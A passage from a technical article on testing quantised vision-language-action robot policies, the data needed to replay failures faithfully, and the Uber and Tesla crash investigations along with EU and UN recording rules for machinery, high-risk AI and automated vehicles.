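| Precision | Largest error, as a share of the action's range | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits, PyTorch | Baseline | 19 of 20 |
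| 16 bits, TensorRT | 0.4% | 18 of 20 |
| 8 bits, TensorRT | 17.0% | 19 of 20 |

The 8-bit version had a worst-case error about 40 times as large as the 16-bit version's but was just as successful. However, it was only partly 8-bit, because TensorRT used 8 bits for the image network and left all 145 transformer layers at 16 bits.

Singh and colleagues' more convincing explanation is that a soft beanbag is easy to grasp in many ways. They warn that a 17% error would probably matter when inserting a rigid part into a tight hole. They also suggest that the policy's repeated predictions may have compensated for the errors, but the robot spent about ten seconds executing all 100 actions before it made a new prediction, so it had few chances to correct itself.

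*ASENA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared FP8 and 16-bit versions of a navigation model on a Unitree G1 humanoid, which carries a Jetson AGX Thor. The model predicts up to eight waypoints, each with a position and a heading. On 256 held-out inputs, the two versions predicted the same first waypoint 90% of the time and the same complete route 75% of the time. Keeping the FP8 version's image encoder at 16 bits raised these figures to 91% and 83%.

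This is a strict test because the model chooses each coordinate from a fixed set of values. A waypoint that moves to the neighbouring value counts as a mismatch, just like one in the opposite direction. Cheng and colleagues point out that agreement isn't the same as successful navigation. They also measured agreement on an earlier checkpoint than the one whose navigation they evaluated, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable.

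### A test sequence for a converted policy

These findings suggest testing a converted policy in the following order:

1. Run the unquantised model in the robot's engine, on the same tasks as the reference model. If success changes, the cause is in the engine or its settings, and quantisation isn't responsible.
2. Quantise the model and replay recorded inputs that include starting positions, failed grasps and unusual lighting. Check the largest error for each part of the action, the worst individual inputs, and any activation close to its number format's limit.
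3. Run both versions in a closed-loop simulation, on identical standard and altered tasks, and look at the results for each task. According to Bukhari and colleagues, 2,000 episodes can reliably detect a change of about 1.6 percentage points, but 200 can detect only changes above 9.4.
4. Run the policy on the robot's own computer, with the final chunk length and the other programs active. Begin with low limits on speed and force, and stop if the motion is jerky.
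5. Alternate between the two versions on the physical robot, with the same object positions for each. Record smoothness and contact forces as well as success.

The second step is for finding faults, not for choosing between versions whose errors are all small. The last step takes more attempts than most of these studies made. A team needs about 93 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 70% to 50%.

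Engineers need to repeat the whole sequence if they change the engine, chip or quantisation method. If they change only the chunk length, they can skip the replay because the network's outputs stay the same.

### Equal success with different internals

A probe or SAE trained on the reference model may not work on a converted policy, even if the policy passes all five steps. This is because behavioural tests can miss changes in the activations, as they did in Duan's 7-bit language model.

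The output layer of OpenVLA-OFT shows how this could happen in a robot policy. Its 28,672 weights are enough to calculate seven numbers from an activation of 4,096 numbers. At least 4,089 independent directions in the activation have no effect on the output of such a layer, so rounding could change the activation along any of them without affecting the robot's movement. A probe that reads one of those directions could then fail even though the robot moves as before.

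A change in behaviour doesn't prove that a probe has failed, either. The jerky version of GR00T may still have represented the blocks accurately and gone wrong only in the last few layers. Its success rate and cosine similarity aren't enough to tell whether this happened.

During the second step, engineers who rely on a probe can save the activations it reads. After correcting for any change of coordinates, they can compare the probe's scores on the two versions. If the probe is part of a failure monitor, they can also count the monitor's missed failures and false alarms in the closed-loop steps, where the deployed policy makes its own mistakes.

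## What must be recorded to analyse a failure afterwards

A converted policy can pass every test and still fail on site. Engineers will then want to replay the failure on a bench, but they can use only what the robot recorded. An ordinary video of a dropped box may show that the gripper opened too early, but it isn't enough to reproduce the model's mistake.

### What a faithful replay needs

A replay is faithful if the model computes the same thing it did on the robot. This requires the same input, the same program and everything else that influenced the output.

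| What to record | What engineers lose without it |
|---|---|
| The tensors that entered the network, including the instruction and the state of the arm | Certainty that the replayed model receives the same input |
| The raw camera frames around a failure | The ability to check the preprocessing |
| The times of image capture, the start and end of each call, and each command | The ability to tell a late command from a wrong one |
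| Checksums of the model and engine files, and the runtime and driver versions | Certainty that they are replaying the same program |
| Calibration files for the cameras and arm, and the statistics that convert outputs to physical units | The link between the network's output and the movement |
| The starting noise | The ability to reproduce the actions from the same images |
| Any internal state that one call passes to the next | The ability to start the replay partway through an attempt |
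| The network's output, the command sent and the position the arm reached | A result to check the replay against, and a way to separate the policy's errors from the controller's |

In the warehouse example, engineers could use the input tensors to investigate the unfamiliar light and the clipped activation. They could find the wrong key in the saved configuration and the late commands in the recorded times.

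Compression can make the first item inaccurate. JPEG and most video formats discard detail, so the stored image differs from the one the network received. In the phone study described earlier, changing only the file format altered some labels. Engineers can store the tensors without loss, or they can compress each image first and give the network the decompressed version. With the second option, the robot acts on the same image it stores, but its policy has to work well on compressed images.

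The starting noise for π0.5 takes little space to store. Even 50 actions of 32 numbers each would need only 6.4 kilobytes at 32 bits per number. A seed, the number that initialises a random-number generator, takes even less space, but it reproduces the noise only with the same generator, so saving the noise itself is safer.

Internal state matters for monitors as well as policies. VLA-FAIL multiplies its old score by 0.9 at every call, so after 44 calls the starting score contributes less than 1% of its original size. At four calls a second, a recording that begins 11 seconds before an alarm is therefore enough to reproduce the score closely. SAFE keeps a running total without shrinking earlier scores, so engineers also need the total at the moment the recording begins.

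### Replay on a different chip

Replaying the calls on a different chip may round numbers differently. Each call in the replay receives the recorded input, so a small difference in one call doesn't affect the next unless the policy carries state between calls.

Differences can still grow within a call to a model such as π0-FAST, which generates its actions as a sequence of tokens, each dependent on the earlier ones. If a rounding difference changes one token, the rest of the sequence may change too. Engineers can limit this by recording the tokens and feeding them back during the replay, so that the model computes each step from the same earlier tokens as in the original run.

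The recorded output provides a basic check on the replay. If the replay produces a different action, its activations may not explain the failure. A matching action is good evidence that the replay is faithful, but not proof, because activations can differ without changing the output.

### How much storage π0.5 would need

Engineers could avoid these doubts by saving the activations while the robot works, but the files would be very large. The language model in π0.5 has 18 layers, and each activation has 2,048 numbers. Its three camera slots take up 768 positions. If the engine also reserves 200 positions for text, the total is 968. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, one activation per position and layer takes

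968 × 2,048 × 18 × 2 bytes ≈ 71 megabytes per call

Grant and colleagues describe a version of the action expert with 18 layers, 1,024 numbers per activation and 50 actions. Saving its activations for all ten refinement steps would take another 18 megabytes.

If calls run back to back and each takes 126 milliseconds, roughly the speed of unconverted PyTorch on a Thor, the language model alone produces about 570 megabytes a second. At the TensorRT engine's 49 milliseconds per call, it produces almost 1.5 gigabytes a second. Larger robots may run more slowly. In *FASTer* (2025), the related model π0 took about 230 milliseconds per call on a robot with three cameras, using PyTorch on a desktop GPU.

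A robot that executes several actions from each chunk doesn't need to call the model continuously. At four calls a second, the storage would be:

| Record | Per call | Per hour |
|---|---|---|
| All 18 layers of the language model | 71 MB | 1 TB |
| One layer, all positions | 4 MB | 57 GB |
| Two input images | 0.3 MB | 4.3 GB |
| One layer, averaged over positions | 4 KB | 59 MB |

### Save everything, save on an alarm, or recompute

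Saving every layer is practical for a short trial, but a robot working an eight-hour shift would fill eight one-terabyte drives.

A rolling buffer needs much less storage. The robot keeps the last 30 seconds in memory, overwriting the oldest data, and saves the buffer permanently when an alarm goes off. At four calls a second, 30 seconds of input images take 36 megabytes and all the language model's activations take 8.6 gigabytes. A Thor may have room for those activations, but an Orin Nano with 8 gigabytes of memory does not.

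The buffer has to be longer than the alarm's delay. In the mug example, the alarm came five to seven seconds after the grasp stalled, so a five-second buffer could miss the moment when the problem began. The robot also saves nothing if the alarm never goes off, so in the earlier example of 50 failures, the 18 that the monitor missed would leave no recording. An emergency stop, a button for workers and a report of an unfinished task can trigger a recording in some of these cases. Engineers also need randomly chosen recordings of normal work to compare with the failures, so they can tell whether an activation is unusual.

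With recomputation, the robot saves only its inputs, and engineers run them through the archived engine later. An hour of operation at four calls a second is 14,400 calls, which take about 12 minutes to replay at 49 milliseconds each. After a failure, engineers can choose which layers to examine, if the engine exposes them. They can also cover part of an image or steer a feature to see whether the action changes, which saved activations alone don't allow.

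For most robots, the best choice seems to be recomputing activations after a failure, together with saving the average activation of one layer as the robot runs. Engineers can compare the saved average with the recomputed one to detect some replays that have diverged even though the actions match. Saving the average adds about 1.4% to the storage needed for the images. A short buffer of full activations is also useful for faults that come and go on the same chip, since a replay may not reproduce them.

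### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and published its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

Investigators used the car's records to reconstruct the last few seconds. The timeline below combines an NTSB summary with Fortune's (2019) account of the NTSB's findings. The entry for 1.3 seconds comes from the NTSB's preliminary report, as described by Streetsblog LA (2018).

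| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The radar detected Herzberg, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| After that | The system changed the classification several times and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path |
| 1.3 seconds | The system determined that the car needed to brake hard |
| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer, at 39 miles per hour |

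At its earlier speed of 43 miles per hour, the car would have been about 108 metres from the point of impact when the radar detected Herzberg and 25 metres away when the system determined that it needed to brake. The records show that the system detected her but changed how it classified her. According to the NTSB report quoted by Streetsblog SF (2019), these changes left it unable to predict her path correctly.

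The NTSB also found that Uber had not enabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, and that the system's design made no allowance for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system while distracted by a personal phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks as a contributing factor.

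A log of classifications can't show why the software classified a person as a vehicle. To find out, engineers would need to replay the sensor data through the same software and examine or alter what the classifier received. Some of that input was available, since the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says the car's cameras recorded its surroundings and Uber's staff regularly reviewed parts of the video. Sensor recordings also let engineers test a fix on the situation in which the software failed, and Fortune reports that Uber told the NTSB how its revised software would have performed.

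Investigators could follow the Uber system's decisions because its separate stages produced readable results, such as an object's class and predicted path. A VLA such as π0.5 turns images into movements without producing a list of objects, so an event log from a robot running it would contain the images and movements but nothing comparable to "classified as a vehicle". A probe could add an estimate such as "box grasped", but investigators would need to know how often that probe was wrong on the deployed model.

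### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

Investigators may be unable to get hold of a good recording. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a stop sign in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car at around 60 miles per hour, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, and the case went to trial in 2025.

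Electrek (2025) reports from the trial transcript that, within about three minutes of the crash, the car had packed sensor video, messages from its internal network and other data into a single file, sent it to Tesla's server and deleted its own copy. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* describes this as standard practice at the time. Deleting a file often only marks its storage space as free, so the contents can survive until the computer overwrites them.

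Tesla said it couldn't find the data. The plaintiffs' lawyers had a hacker known as greentheonly examine a forensic copy of the Autopilot computer's storage. According to a Washington Post report quoted by FlowingData (2025), the hacker found the data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety, The Spokesman-Review reports. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $42.5 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025).

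The recovered files could help establish what the car's sensors recorded and what the driver and car did. Video and vehicle data alone wouldn't show how Autopilot's neural networks processed the scene. Engineers would need the 2019 software, its settings and a compatible computer to recompute the networks' activations.

A robot manufacturer can make such a dispute less likely by keeping the robot's copy until the owner or an investigator confirms that another copy is safe. The robot can also give the owner a checksum of the file immediately after an accident, without showing them the contents. Anyone who later receives the file can use the checksum to confirm that nobody has altered it.

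### What the law requires manufacturers to record

Event logs record facts such as when a robot stopped or which software it was running. To analyse a model's internals after a failure, engineers also need its activations, so the manufacturer must either save them or keep the inputs and a working engine with which to recompute them. The EU's recording rules for machinery and high-risk AI require logging but don't expressly require manufacturers to do either.

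#### Machinery

The EU Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), covers many industrial robots but not ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules. It requires a machine to be able to identify the software it needs to operate safely, and to collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. That evidence could help an investigator find a mistaken configuration key like the one in the warehouse.

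Manufacturers must also enable a log of interventions and of safety-software versions uploaded after the machine goes on sale or into use. The log must cover the five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that can operate autonomously must also record data on the safety-related decisions of their software-based safety systems and keep it for one year.

That additional requirement comes closest to covering a model's reasoning, but it applies only to systems that perform a safety function, such as stopping an arm when a person approaches. If a separate system does this, the VLA that moves the arm may fall outside the requirement. It's also unclear whether a policy that doesn't change after installation counts as self-evolving. The regulation doesn't specify which data describe a decision, so a manufacturer could argue that a sensor reading and a stop command are enough.

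#### High-risk AI

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Neither article mentions activations.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include some uses of cameras to identify people remotely. They apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products.

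The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's detailed requirements apply directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the relevant parts of the Act, including Articles 12 and 19, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Commission adopts them, robot makers won't know exactly what their logs must contain.

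Some robot policies won't count as high-risk, because under the Omnibus, AI used solely for automation or convenience doesn't perform a safety function. But the definition of a safety component also includes parts whose failure endangers people or property, so a policy that controls a heavy arm could still count as one.

#### Automated vehicles

The UN's new rules for automated driving, which governments approved in June, will require a data storage system for safety-relevant information (UN News, 2026). In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object to the rules, draft Regulation No. 185. They will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object. UN News had expected them to enter into force about a month after its June report.

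GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, summarises guidance on what an automated driving system must record. This includes when automated driving starts and stops, departures from the conditions the system was designed for, and fallback responses. During a collision or another triggering event, the system must also record the vehicle's motion and sensor information. An amendment to the draft made camera images mandatory from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after.

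According to the British transport research company TRL, recorded data can show whether a person or the system was driving and whether the system followed its fallback procedure. This is especially useful in a driverless car because, as the engineering association SAE International notes in *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), the driving system may be the only source of evidence about a collision.

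How often a vehicle records data affects what investigators can reconstruct. The UN working group on data recorders recently chose ten samples a second over two for a related regulation on event data recorders. Regulators wanted more detail for accident reconstruction, though manufacturers had objected to the burden. At 43 miles per hour, a car travels 9.6 metres between samples at two a second and 1.9 metres at ten a second.

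The working group also agreed on definitions for "detected objects". These definitions suit a system like Uber's, which produces a list of objects. It's less clear what a manufacturer should record if its driving model computes steering directly from images, without producing such a list.

| Rules | Main recording duty | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, machinery in general | Interventions and safety-software versions, for five years after each upload | 20 January 2027 |
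| Machinery Regulation, self-evolving machines | Safety-related decisions by software-based safety systems, kept for one year | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, uses listed in Annex III | Automatic event logs, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, regulated products still covered directly | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, high-risk AI | New requirements that reflect the AI Act | By 2 August 2028 |
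| UN Regulation No. 185 | Driving events, with sensor information around collisions | Around 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object |

A manufacturer could keep a log of events and software versions and still be unable to replay the policy or apply a probe to it.

### Privacy

The Omnibus states that EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the AI Act. A manufacturer whose robots film people at work therefore needs a lawful reason to keep the images and shouldn't keep more of them than that reason justifies. A rolling buffer helps because the robot overwrites most images within seconds.

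Blurring faces before storage protects workers but changes the input, so a replay may not match the original run. Engineers can instead blur the images before they reach the policy, so that the robot acts on the same images it stores, but they would have to check that it still avoids people reliably. Otherwise, the manufacturer can encrypt the original images, restrict access to the replay system and show blurred copies to anyone who only needs to watch the video.

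Saving activations instead of images doesn't necessarily protect privacy. Buurmeijer and colleagues recovered the position of a robot's gripper from averaged activations, and a similar probe might reveal whether a person was present. Manufacturers should treat saved activations as potentially personal data unless tests show that they don't contain personal information.

### Who can use the records

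The logs required by the Machinery Regulation exist "exclusively" to show that a machine meets the regulation's requirements when a national authority makes a reasoned request. This clause does not give an injured worker the right to see the logs, so the worker may have to ask a court for access. It also leaves some doubt about whether the manufacturer may use the same logs for debugging. A separate engineering log would avoid that question, but the manufacturer would still need to justify any personal data in it.

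The vehicle rules are clearer about protecting data than about who can read it. According to the law firm Sidley, a parallel draft, the UN's global technical regulation, would protect stored driving data against unauthorised access and manipulation and set requirements for its format and accessibility. The UN working group planned separate guidance on access, including what "readily accessible" means.

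The Omnibus gives one regulator, the EU's AI Office, a broader power to order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain them and retain data. This power covers only systems the Office itself supervises, and it doesn't extend to high-risk AI in machinery.

To analyse a robot policy, investigators need its log, the archived engine, its runtime and a matching computer. The manufacturer may regard the engine and runtime as trade secrets. It could keep them on a locked bench and let an independent investigator choose the inputs, layers and tests. The investigator could then check, without taking away a copy of the model, that the bench reproduces the recorded actions.
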